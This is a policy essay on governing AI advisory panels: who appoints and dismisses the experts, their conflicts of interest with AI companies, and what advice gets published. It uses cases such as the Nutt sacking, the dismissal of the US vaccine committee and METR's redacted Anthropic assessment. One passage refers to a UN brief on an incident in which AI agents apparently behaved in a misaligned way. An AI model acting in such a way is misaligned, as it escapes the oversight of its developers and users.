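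Documents are also limited because a company can leave things out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which campaign groups and researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it would learn more from that than from a questionnaire.

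The three bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the first, co-chairs the second and sits on the third. The UN report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on incomplete evidence or risk acting too late, and cites the International AI Safety Report for it. This is not improper, since few people know the field so well, but a minister who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two independent confirmations. Open publication helps because anyone can trace a claim through the references and see whether it rests on one source or several.

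Governments can ignore the two international reports without breaking any rule, and the Global Dialogue cannot enforce anything. Of the three, only the EU panel can oblige an official to respond, but the public might never find out what the response was. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but does not mention alerts. If the AI Office had to publish each alert and its reasons for closing it, with trade secrets removed, it would be much harder to hide a warning that most of the panel had voted to send.

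## Who appoints, pays and dismisses the advisers

The European Commission appoints and pays the members of the EU's scientific panel, and can decline to reappoint them. Some people support this arrangement, arguing that ministers listen to advisers they picked themselves and that a new government should not be stuck with its predecessor's experts. Even a senator protesting a mass dismissal of advisers accepted in a letter that "every President has the right to their own advisors" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025).

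The opposing view is that advisers who can be dismissed will soften their advice. After the same dismissal, Bellovin (2025), who had served on or worked with two of the old committees, predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* that the new ones would tell the president what he wanted to hear.

### Four levers

A government can control advisers by appointing them, paying for their work, setting their agenda or dismissing them. Different people may hold these powers.

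| | Appointment | Money | Agenda | Dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | Chief Scientific Adviser | UK government; most members unpaid | Mainly the Cabinet Office; sub-groups can add work | Chief Scientific Adviser can stop inviting a member |
| JASON | Existing members | Pentagon contract, plus agencies that order studies | Agencies propose; members insist on answerable questions | JASON's own management; the Pentagon can drop the contract |
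| OTA | Evenly split congressional board chose the director | Congress | Committee chairs, with the board's approval | Board could dismiss the director |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Donor governments and a philanthropic fund | UN members set tasks; the panel chooses subjects for briefs | Terms end after three years |
| EU panel | European Commission | Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | AI Office; members can start alerts | Commission can decline to renew after two years |

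JASON has the most freedom to choose its own members. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2020 that nobody could skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies or unqualified people, as the Trump administration had recently done with another Pentagon panel, the Defense Business Board. But a government that can't control who the advisers are may well try to control them through funding instead. The Pentagon could still cancel JASON's contract, and Congress closed OTA by cutting off its money.

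### A sacking and the rules that followed

David Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the British government's independent expert body on drugs. In 2008 ministers decided to move cannabis from class C to the more serious class B against the council's advice. Batty (2009) reported in *Gordon Brown sacks drugs advisor after critical remarks* that Nutt accused ministers of "devaluing and distorting" the evidence.

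One home secretary reprimanded Nutt for his remarks. Her successor, Alan Johnson, sacked him in October 2009, after Nutt published a lecture citing his own research that ranked alcohol as more harmful than most class B drugs. Johnson wrote that he had lost confidence in Nutt's "ability to advise me" (Institute of Alcohol Studies, *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*). Within a week, two other members of the council had resigned in protest and the government had ordered an inquiry into it (Corbyn, 2009, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*).

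Johnson's best argument is that a minister can't easily work with a chair who publicly attacks settled policy. The difficulty is real, but a minister can rebut a chair's lecture in a speech instead of dismissing the chair. The sacking also did not improve the advice on cannabis, which ministers had already rejected.

The government then wrote principles for its dealings with independent scientific advisers. The draft said the two sides should "work together to reach a shared position" and that neither should undermine mutual trust, according to the British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published*. Ministers dropped the clause on a shared position from the final version in March 2010 but kept the one on trust, which Corbyn (2010), in *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, described as a condition of advisers keeping their jobs. Scientists'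 organisations disagreed about whether to accept the trust clause.

The final text, in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), protects advisers' freedom to publish and present their research. But the trust clause gave later ministers a written ground for dismissing a critic, which Johnson had lacked. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) had instead called for a code of conduct that bound ministers. According to the UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), a Commons committee wanted the principles in the Ministerial Code, the rules for ministers' own behaviour.

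### Letting the terms run out

The UK government set up its AI Council in 2019 to advise on AI policy, with members serving for up to three years. It did not have to dismiss anyone to replace the council. In July 2023 it announced that the members' terms were ending and that a "wider group" of experts would advise the science department on AI and other subjects. It had not yet named them, according to Thom Carter in *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council*.

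A month earlier, former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague had called for the council to be dissolved. They said official channels had missed the transformer and the language models built with it until ChatGPT was headline news. They wanted more advice from the leading technology companies.

The council missed the main development in its field, which is the best argument for letting a government replace its advisers. But appointing new members could have fixed that. Instead, the government gave much of the work to an internal taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, which later became the AI Security Institute. The government promised to keep drawing on former council members' expertise, but they no longer had a body through which to disagree with it collectively.

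### Clearing every committee at once

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of the US Department of Homeland Security ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. He cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" in his memo, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The department invited members to reapply, according to Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership*.

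The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its non-government members while it was investigating a Chinese hack of American telecommunications systems, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). An anonymous source quoted in *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* called the investigation "dead". In March the Department of Homeland Security gave notice that it was ending its discretionary committees.

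The senator who accepted the president's right to choose advisers objected that no qualified replacements were ready. That seems the right objection. A new president might reasonably want different people on an AI board, but the department removed the existing members before it had anyone to replace them.

### The vaccine committee and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. His department called this a step to restore public trust in vaccines. He named the first replacements two days later.

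The new committee voted to downgrade recommendations on Covid-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns, and the CDC adopted the changes. In January 2026, officials cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without involving the committee.

Medical groups sued, relying partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs committees that advise the executive branch. The Act requires each committee to have a charter and to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and the work it has to do. Agencies must also guard against improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members.

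In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had probably broken this law. In the order, which government lawyers attached to Woodward and Zorn's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), Murphy wrote that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Kennedy's selection process had taken less than four months, compared with the usual period of about two years. Murphy suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's disputed votes and the January changes.

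He did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. The Act's balance rule limits a minister's choice of replacements, but it doesn't stop a minister from dismissing a whole committee. Its protection also came nine months after the dismissals, and after three disputed votes. Some of the detailed rules are also easy to change. A federal regulation required agencies to have a written plan for balance when they set up or renewed a committee, until the government removed the requirement in December 2025.

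The remedy also left the committee without enough members to vote. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), from a medical society that joined the lawsuit, said recommendations on measles and seasonal vaccines had stalled. Medical societies had issued their own guidance, but one doctor who supported this called it "a Band-Aid". The health department was accepting nominations for new members until the end of December.

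Woodward and Zorn argued that courts should not vet individual advisers. They said an appointment to an advisory body has no legal effect, so it injures nobody, and a court should wait until an official acts on the advice. The appeal judges also doubted Murphy's remedy. At a hearing in October, the chief judge said it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026).

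If the government's argument succeeds, the Act would do little for an AI panel. A report on whether a model can hack a power station may have no legal consequences, unlike vaccine recommendations, which affect what doctors have to do and what insurers pay for. A panel's founders could improve its chances by writing the expertise it needs into its charter, since Murphy used the vaccine committee's charter to judge its members. A statute would be better, because a department can revise a charter. A new charter narrowed the vaccine committee's role in June 2026.

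### Would the usual protections have helped?

There is little sign in these cases that advisers softened their advice out of fear, though advisers who did so quietly would be hard to spot. Nutt kept talking after a reprimand, and SAGE's co-chairs told ministers in 2020 that a reopening plan was close to foolhardy. The visible damage came from replacing advisers wholesale or having none, so protections are most useful if they prevent those two things.

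Fixed terms do this only if they are staggered. The AI Council's members all reached the end of their terms together, so the government could close the council by not renewing or replacing them. If a third of the seats came up each year, a new minister could change the membership gradually. Members whose terms had ended could stay until their successors arrived. But fixed terms give little protection if the minister can end them early.

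That requires a rule that ministers may remove members only for cause, meaning reasons set out in advance, such as misconduct or an undeclared financial interest. Neither Johnson's "lost confidence" nor Homeland Security's general wish to save money would have qualified. The UK would have to drop the clause on mutual trust or define it much more narrowly, because a minister can call almost any public criticism a breach of trust. Even then, a department could abolish the whole committee, as Homeland Security did with its discretionary committees. Only a statute that reserves closure to the legislature would prevent that, and the legislature could still close the committee itself, as Congress did with OTA.

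Financial protection would have made little difference to Nutt or the vaccine advisers, since nobody used money against them. It matters more for bodies like JASON, whose long contract protected it only until the contract ran out. Multi-year funding should therefore come up for renewal well before it expires. Pooled funding would stop any one sponsor from closing the body. The nuclear weapons agency's rescue of JASON in 2019 had a similar effect, but it was improvised and lucky.

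A right to start studies without being asked would let advisers examine subjects a minister avoids. In May 2025 Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting the vaccine committee. Its members could have used such a right to publish a review of the order, but he dismissed them 13 days later. The cyber board lost its members during an investigation. Advisers also need a right to finish studies, and a simple way to provide it would be to keep members in place until they have reported on any inquiry already under way.

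The last protection is a duty on ministers to reply. The UK's rule that departments should explain decisions that go against scientific advice is only a guideline, so ministers can give a thin explanation or none. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to keep a record of who overrode a warning. They argue that the record would protect people who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not those who ignored a warning without giving a written reason. Ministers might accept such a duty more readily if they saw that it could protect them too.

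The vaccine case suggests that a duty to give reasons works when a court can enforce it. Murphy objected that officials had bypassed the committee in January and had not explained why they relied instead on three agency heads from outside the CDC. The government did not appeal against that part of the ruling, so the earlier childhood schedule survived for now. The people who had advised on it did not get their seats back.

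### Are protected advisers easier to ignore?

Ministers sometimes ignore even the advisers they control. The British government overruled Nutt's council on cannabis while it had the power to sack him, and American officials bypassed the vaccine committee in January after Kennedy had chosen its members. These cases weaken the main argument against independent advisory bodies, which is that ministers will ignore a body they cannot control. OTA's history gives that argument some support, since most members of Congress could manage without its reports.

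The vaccine committee had influence because other decisions depended on its advice. An AI panel could have similar influence if, for example, a law required the government to consult it before licensing a model. Ministers and companies would then have more reason to want friendly people on the panel, so its legal protection should increase along with its role. A panel that only publishes background reports needs less protection.

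A minister who wants a trusted confidant can have one in addition to the panel. The UK Government's principles cover independent advisers but not departmental chief scientific advisers or other civil servants, who have separate codes. The minister could keep choosing those officials and ask them for a second opinion on the panel's findings, but would not be able to dismiss the panel's members.

### What evidence would settle it

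These cases can't show how often advisers leave out unwelcome points, because such omissions, unlike sackings, usually go unreported. A better test would be to ask several bodies with different protections for their members the same question about the same AI model. If only the bodies whose members were easy to remove kept giving the answers their governments wanted, that would be good evidence that members were holding back or that their selection was biased. Researchers could help distinguish the two by interviewing former members anonymously and asking whether they had ever left out something they believed.

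Researchers could also compare American committees before and after the government dropped the rule on balance plans in December 2025, to see whether their membership became narrower and their advice more agreeable. They should test the other side's claim too, by counting how often ministers act on advice they did not want. If ministers do so much more often when they chose the advisers and could remove them, that would be a strong reason to accept weaker protection for advisers.

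## Experts with ties to AI companies

Secure terms and a guaranteed budget protect advisers from ministers, but they don't prevent advisers from having a stake in the company whose model is under review. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a developer, own its shares, run a laboratory on its grants or hope to work there one day. A government that excludes them all may end up with a panel that doesn't know which questions to ask, but including them may in effect let the developer advise on its own product.

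Britain faced this choice in 2023, when it set up the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The government wanted a "neutral third party" to evaluate models, so that companies would not be assessing their own. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that the taskforce's researchers had experience at places such as DeepMind and Microsoft. Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an angel investor. The taskforce said it had increased its frontier research experience about tenfold in 11 weeks, to more than 50 years. It could hardly have done that without hiring people who had worked for AI companies.

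### Keep them out, or let them in and manage the conflict

ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group to the European Commission, argues for strictly excluding experts with ties to AI companies. AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and ICCL thinks this makes it impossible for the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts of interest on the EU's panel, as the AI Act calls for. The letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who says conflicts must be eliminated. ICCL also warns that developers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, and cites a recent pharmaceuticals case.

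The weak point is the supply of impartial experts. ICCL told the Commission that it would not be difficult to fill an excellent and impartial panel. But that claim conflicts, at least in part, with the same letter's quotation from an American official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in some fields.

People who favour including these experts argue that insiders know things nobody has written down, such as which safety tests a developer tried and dropped. They propose that members declare their interests and recuse themselves when a conflict arises. But a member who recuses themselves from a vote may already have shaped the discussion.

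ICCL suggested that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts of interest, it could put those with conflicts on the AI Act's separate advisory forum. This fallback seems better than either position, because a panel can question a company's engineers as witnesses without letting them vote on how to interpret their evidence.

The European Commission's draft rules required members to have no conflict of interest, but the final version required only independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Commission then filled all 60 seats, so a panel can exclude AI providers' current employees and still find enough members.

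### Which rules reach which ties

| Tie | Rule that can reach it | What can slip through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity | Sale of the shares, or exclusion | Stock options, and stakes held through a fund |
| Employment | Ban on current staff; waiting period for former staff | Loyalty to old colleagues |
| Research funding | Disclosure, and recusal from work on the funder | Grants to a department instead of a person |
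| Access to models | Access that the developer cannot withdraw | Favours such as earlier or deeper access |
| Philanthropic money | Disclosure of donors | The donor's own investments |
| Future jobs | Waiting period after serving | Hopes that nobody declares |
| Intellectual commitment | Balanced membership | Opinions that the whole field shares |

Equity is the easiest tie to deal with because an adviser can sell it. It also outlasts employment, so someone who left a developer two years ago may have no salary from it but still hold a large part of their savings in its shares.

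Access is harder to address because the people who test models need the developers' cooperation. Developers largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges, and tensions have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish. A tester who owns no shares and takes no fee may still judge a developer leniently to get access to its next model. A legal right to access would remove that incentive, which disclosure leaves in place.

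Rules often miss indirect funding. American drug advisory committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom belong to groups that drug companies help fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has paid less attention to those ties than to its scientists' ties. An AI panel with seats for civil society would need to ask who funds the groups its members come from.

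Declaration forms handle intellectual commitment worse than any other tie. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how doctors wrote guidance on Lyme disease, quotes a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence against it. The warning applies equally to a scientist who has spent a decade predicting catastrophe from AI and to one who has spent it calling such predictions hype. On the EU panel's form, candidates state whether they have "defended an opinion" in the field in the past five years, which nearly every good candidate must have done.

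The UN panel's first thematic brief, on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, has already drawn a complaint of this sort. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure to align the model, when in their view it was a failure of corporate oversight. They think this distracts from the developer's liability. The complaint is somewhat overstated, because the brief does discuss liability and attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. But a panel with more lawyers and security engineers in prominent positions might well have started from the company's conduct.

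Experts should not have to recuse themselves from subjects on which they hold strong views, because a panel whose members all did so would have nobody left. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change distinguishes strong views from conflicts of interest, and handles strong views by balancing its author teams. The same approach seems right for AI.

### Do ties change advice?

The best evidence comes from the FDA's drug committees, whose members declare their interests and vote in public. The FDA acted in line with most of these votes from 2010 to 2021. When the two disagreed, the FDA favoured approval more often than its advisers did, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

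*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members stood aside. Conflicts were weakly linked to votes. Removing the members with conflicts would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings but would not have changed any outcome.

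*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used more data, covering 1,379 members over 15 years, and separated the ties by type. Members whose only financial interest was in the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds of members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, the chances for these two groups would be roughly 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

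A professor with small grants from four AI developers may therefore be less worrying than one with a large stake in a single company. But a drug vote mostly concerns one company's product, so it can't show whether people with ties across an industry share a preference for light regulation, the bias that would matter most when an AI panel advises on licensing.

The studies also can't prove that the ties caused the votes. Companies may choose advisers who already think well of their products and would have voted the same way without the money. Researchers could see only declared interests, and the FDA had already screened the members. Ties might influence AI panels more, though nobody seems to have tested this. A drug committee receives clinical trial data in a form that the regulator specifies, while an AI panel often has to interpret tests that the developer designed, and thin evidence probably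 leaves more room for a member's leanings.

### How much to declare, and to whom

International bodies differ most in how much of an expert's declaration of interests they make public. Tucker and colleagues describe the range in their July critique of the UN panel. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them, under a policy set by its member governments.

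Some bodies also prohibit certain interests outright. The EU's food safety authority places unconditional restrictions on people who work for the food industry or hold investments in it, and screens other interests individually, as EFSA's *Trusted science* explains. Officials therefore don't have to negotiate over the most obvious conflicts.

The EU's AI panel follows a similar pattern. Its ban on employees of AI providers also covers anyone who has a contract with one, and it applies from the day of application to the end of the term. Everything else goes on a form, which the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) sets out. Candidates must declare:

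- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts in the past five years
- research support in the same period, including support to their institution
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
- relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child

Declaring an interest does not disqualify anyone. Officials decide whether the interest is a conflict, and can then refuse the appointment or keep the member out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes. The form covers most of the ties in the table, including grants to a department. It has no specific question about job offers a member hopes to receive or free access to models, but its final question covers anything else that could undermine independence.

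The Commission publishes the forms but asks search engines not to list them. One argument for this is privacy, since the forms can name relatives. But a journalist who searches for a member's name may never find the form, so the medicines agency's searchable database seems the better model.

Hogarth's appointment combined divestment with recusal. This works well for an investor, who can sell the shares that raise the most direct conflict, stand aside from matters that involve the remaining holdings, and keep the knowledge that made the appointment worthwhile. It works less well for a professor, who can't sell a grant, or an employee, who would have to resign. It also suits an ordinary member better than a chair, who can't stand aside from many decisions and still lead the work. Selling shares also doesn't stop an investor from going back to investing in AI afterwards.

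### The UN panel's members and their donors

UN rules require the panel's members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had published no individual declarations when it issued its first report in July. They proposed publishing the declarations and setting up a standing committee with rules on recusal.

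In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the Byline Times investigation *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

At least one link of this kind is public record. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has also given money to LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Bengio founded. These links alone don't establish that such money affects what the panel writes.

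The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if the company prospers. But in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that activists had manufactured public distrust of the technology. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium to a small circle of donors that includes Tallinn, according to Fortune (2025). So critics can use the same donor to argue that an expert is too soft on AI companies or too hard on them. Testing either claim would require comparing what members with and without such donors argued for during drafting, and the panel has published no record that would allow this.

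The UN's acknowledgement is less damaging than it sounds, because screening 40 experts ought to turn up some conflicts. *One Expert, Many Seats*, a newsletter article about Bengio's many roles (Kahl, 2026), reports that officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal. Readers need to know which experts recused themselves, and from which matters.

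Kahl describes a similar gap in Britain. Bengio sits on the expert advisory board of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756. In October, a member of the House of Lords asked about the board's role, its members' declarations and any recusals. The government replied that the board has no part in choosing grants, which is a real safeguard, and that the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. It did not address declarations or recusals, though a sentence on who had declared what would have settled most of the matter. There is no sign of wrongdoing, and the government had announced the project openly.

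### Where independent experts could come from

People who leave AI companies are one source of experts. In February 2026, safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with "deep reservations" about its strategy, according to Euronews (2026). In October, Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories.

If many employees left AI companies in protest, governments would have more experts to choose from who did not depend on a developer's salary. But the companies would lose the employees most likely to object from within, and panels would lose potential witnesses inside the companies. People who leave in protest tend to have strong views about their former employer and may still own its shares. They would be valuable panel members, but a panel would also need people who had left for other reasons or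 had never worked at the company.

Auditing may become another source of independent experts. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, and California created an official designation for organisations that verify AI systems, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. These measures should create jobs for specialists outside the AI companies. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, they too will have ties to the companies.

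Several proposals from 2026 try to keep auditors independent of the AI companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Another proposal would bar lead auditors from holding equity in the firm they audit. That rule would be easy to check, and governments could apply it to advisory panels immediately.

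Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. This would make reviewers more independent but reduce the supply of experts with current knowledge. If a researcher took Bengio's advice and then had to wait two years, much of what they knew would be about models no longer in use. A sensible compromise is to apply the wait only to reviews of the former employer, so that someone who has just left OpenAI could review a Google model straight away. The panel should still record the connection, since the reviewer may want their former employer's rival to do badly.

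### Twelve advisers and one developer's model

Suppose a government asks a panel of twelve whether a developer's new model is safe to release, and four of the members have ties to that developer. One works there, and another left last year but still has shares. The third is a professor whose laboratory runs partly on the developer's grants. The fourth directs a non-profit that tests models. It relies on the developer for early access, and its main donor has invested in the company.

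| Rule | What happens to the four | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict exclusion | All leave, and eight members decide | That nobody on the panel has ties |
| EU AI panel | The employee cannot be a member; officials decide on the other three | Published declarations |
| European Medicines Agency | The employee and the shareholder leave; officials may restrict the other two | Searchable declarations |
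| World Health Organization | Officials decide case by case, and can keep members out of the conclusions | Interests disclosed before the meeting |
| Climate panel | A committee reviews all four in confidence | Little about individuals |
| Divestment and recusal | The former employee sells the shares; the others stand aside or give up the tie | Depends on whether the government publishes the terms |

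The non-profit director's tie to an AI company is the most likely to go unnoticed. The EU form would probably reveal the donor's grant, but it doesn't cover the donor's other investments. The director might also be the only member who had tested the model, so removing them would weaken the panel most.

The drug studies allow a rough estimate of how much ties could affect a panel's vote. Suppose the case is so close that each member without ties is equally likely to vote for or against release, and that members vote independently. If no one on the panel had ties, at least seven of the twelve would vote for release 39% of the time. If the four members with ties leaned towards the developer as much as Pham-Kanter's members with a financial interest in one company, this would rise to 48%, and if they leaned as much as the advisory board members, to 70%. Real members influence one another, and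 Lurie and colleagues' results suggest that votes are seldom this close. Ties would therefore usually matter less, though a government is most likely to need a panel when the answer is not obvious.

For this question, the panel should remove the employee, and should also remove the shareholder unless they sell their shares first. The professor and the director could present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the other members reach a conclusion. The developer's staff could appear as witnesses. When the panel considers a different company's model, the professor and the director could take full part, provided they have no ties to that company.

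Recusal can also unintentionally help the developer. If the panel of twelve needed a majority of all its members to send a warning, as the EU's panel does for a qualified alert, and four members were recused, seven of the remaining eight would have to vote for it. Each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against the warning. The threshold should instead be a majority of the members eligible to vote on that developer, with a minimum number present so that two or three people can't issue a warning alone.

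## What advisers may keep secret and what they should publish

Outsiders need to know who sits on the panel to check whether advisers with a conflict of interest stood aside, but publishing the names can expose members to threats. Arguments about secrecy are often unproductive because people treat the advice as a single document that must be either published or kept secret.

Governments and companies usually give some mix of five reasons for secrecy. The advice may draw on intelligence or on a developer's trade secrets. A finding, such as a working method for breaking into a network, may be dangerous in itself. Advisers may speak less freely if their tentative views might be made public, and they may need protection from people who dislike their conclusions. But publishing advice lets outside experts correct mistakes, as glaciologists did with the climate panel's claim about the Himalayas.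 It also gives people more reason to trust the advice and lets them see when a minister has departed from it.

These reasons apply to different parts of the advice.

| | Best reason to withhold | Best reason to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Threats to advisers | Outsiders can check interests and spot missing expertise |
| Minutes | Candour | Readers can see what the panel considered, and when |
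| Evidence | National security, trade secrets, methods an attacker could copy | Other experts can find mistakes |
| Conclusions | The conclusion may itself point to a weakness | Everyone knows what the advisers told ministers |
| Options | Ministers may need to consider drastic measures in private | Voters can see what ministers turned down |

A developer's trade secrets might justify cutting a chart of training costs from a report, but they don't justify hiding a finding that the model is dangerous. The need for candour is a reason to leave speakers' names out of the minutes, as SAGE did, but it is little reason to withhold the evidence they discussed. Policy options are probably the hardest case. A minister who is considering a ban on a model may not want its developer to hear about it and rush the release. That reason no longer applies once the minister has decided.

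### How SAGE came to publish

SAGE first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. The government published the first of SAGE's Covid-19 papers on 20 March, three days before the lockdown. It released the names of participants on 4 May, the day Independent SAGE held its first public meeting, and began publishing the minutes on 29 May, 128 days after SAGE's first meeting on Covid-19.

Vallance came to think that SAGE should have started publishing earlier. If the February minutes had been public in February, an epidemiologist outside the group could have noticed that nobody was working out when to impose the measures on SAGE's list, or for how long. An email to one of the modellers might have been enough to get lockdown modelled sooner. When the minutes came out at the end of May, outsiders could only explain what had gone wrong. The first wave was also mostly over before they could check ministers'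 claims to be "following the science" against the minutes.

Whitty worried about publishing participants' names. Scientists who advised during the pandemic, often without pay, faced personal attacks, abuse and threats, which Hallett condemned as unacceptable. It is hard to say how much a published list adds to this, because the best-known advisers were on television anyway. But a behavioural scientist who attended a few meetings had not chosen public exposure.

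Protecting advisers seems better than keeping their names secret, and JASON's near-anonymity goes much further than safety requires. Hallett recommended standard terms of appointment that include support services, advice on personal and online security, and a procedure for escalating specific concerns. The Cabinet Office replied that SAGE participants already receive detailed security advice, and that GO-Science will update their terms by 2027. An AI panel will need these protections from its first day, since it may anger both people who think AI will kill everyone and people who have invested heavily in it. If a member faces a specific threat, the panel could leave that person's name off its published list and say that it has done so.

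### Routine publication or discretion

Hallett recommended that, in future emergencies, the UK's governments routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups at the earliest opportunity. This would cover economic and social advice as well as scientific advice. Governments could make exceptions for good reasons, such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security or legal privilege.

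In its reply of March 2026, the government keeps much more discretion. It cites 2024 guidance under which SAGE's papers and minutes will appear "as and when appropriate". GO-Science will try to publish as soon as practicable, with sensitive material removed. But the reply leaves "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of sharing advice against factors such as the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

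The Cabinet Office argues that sharing technical advice could cause harm if an emergency has novel aspects, and this could easily be true of an AI system that attacks computer networks. Hallett's exception for national security would probably cover that case, though it would be better to list dangerous methods as a separate exception. Immature advice is a weaker reason for secrecy, since a panel can label a result as preliminary.

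Public opinion should not be on the list of reasons for withholding advice. Ministers would be most tempted to use it when the advice shows that a popular policy is dangerous or an unpopular one is necessary, which is when the public has a particularly strong interest in reading the advice. The reply's specific promise also covers only SAGE, so a minister could publish the scientific case against a model and withhold the economic case for leaving it on sale, or the reverse.

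Hallett's rule requires an official who wants to withhold a paper to give a reason from a known list. In practice, the government's version instead leaves an outsider who wants the paper to argue that publication is appropriate, usually without having read it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The government owned SAGE's papers and could release them whenever it liked, but in frontier AI a company often owns the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The question matters because AI that helps build its successors could improve faster than anyone can regulate it.

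Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Most of METR's team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

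The published evidence leaves the question fairly open. Anthropic's combined score across many benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated that as very loose evidence. Its final judgement rested partly on material that nobody else could see, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

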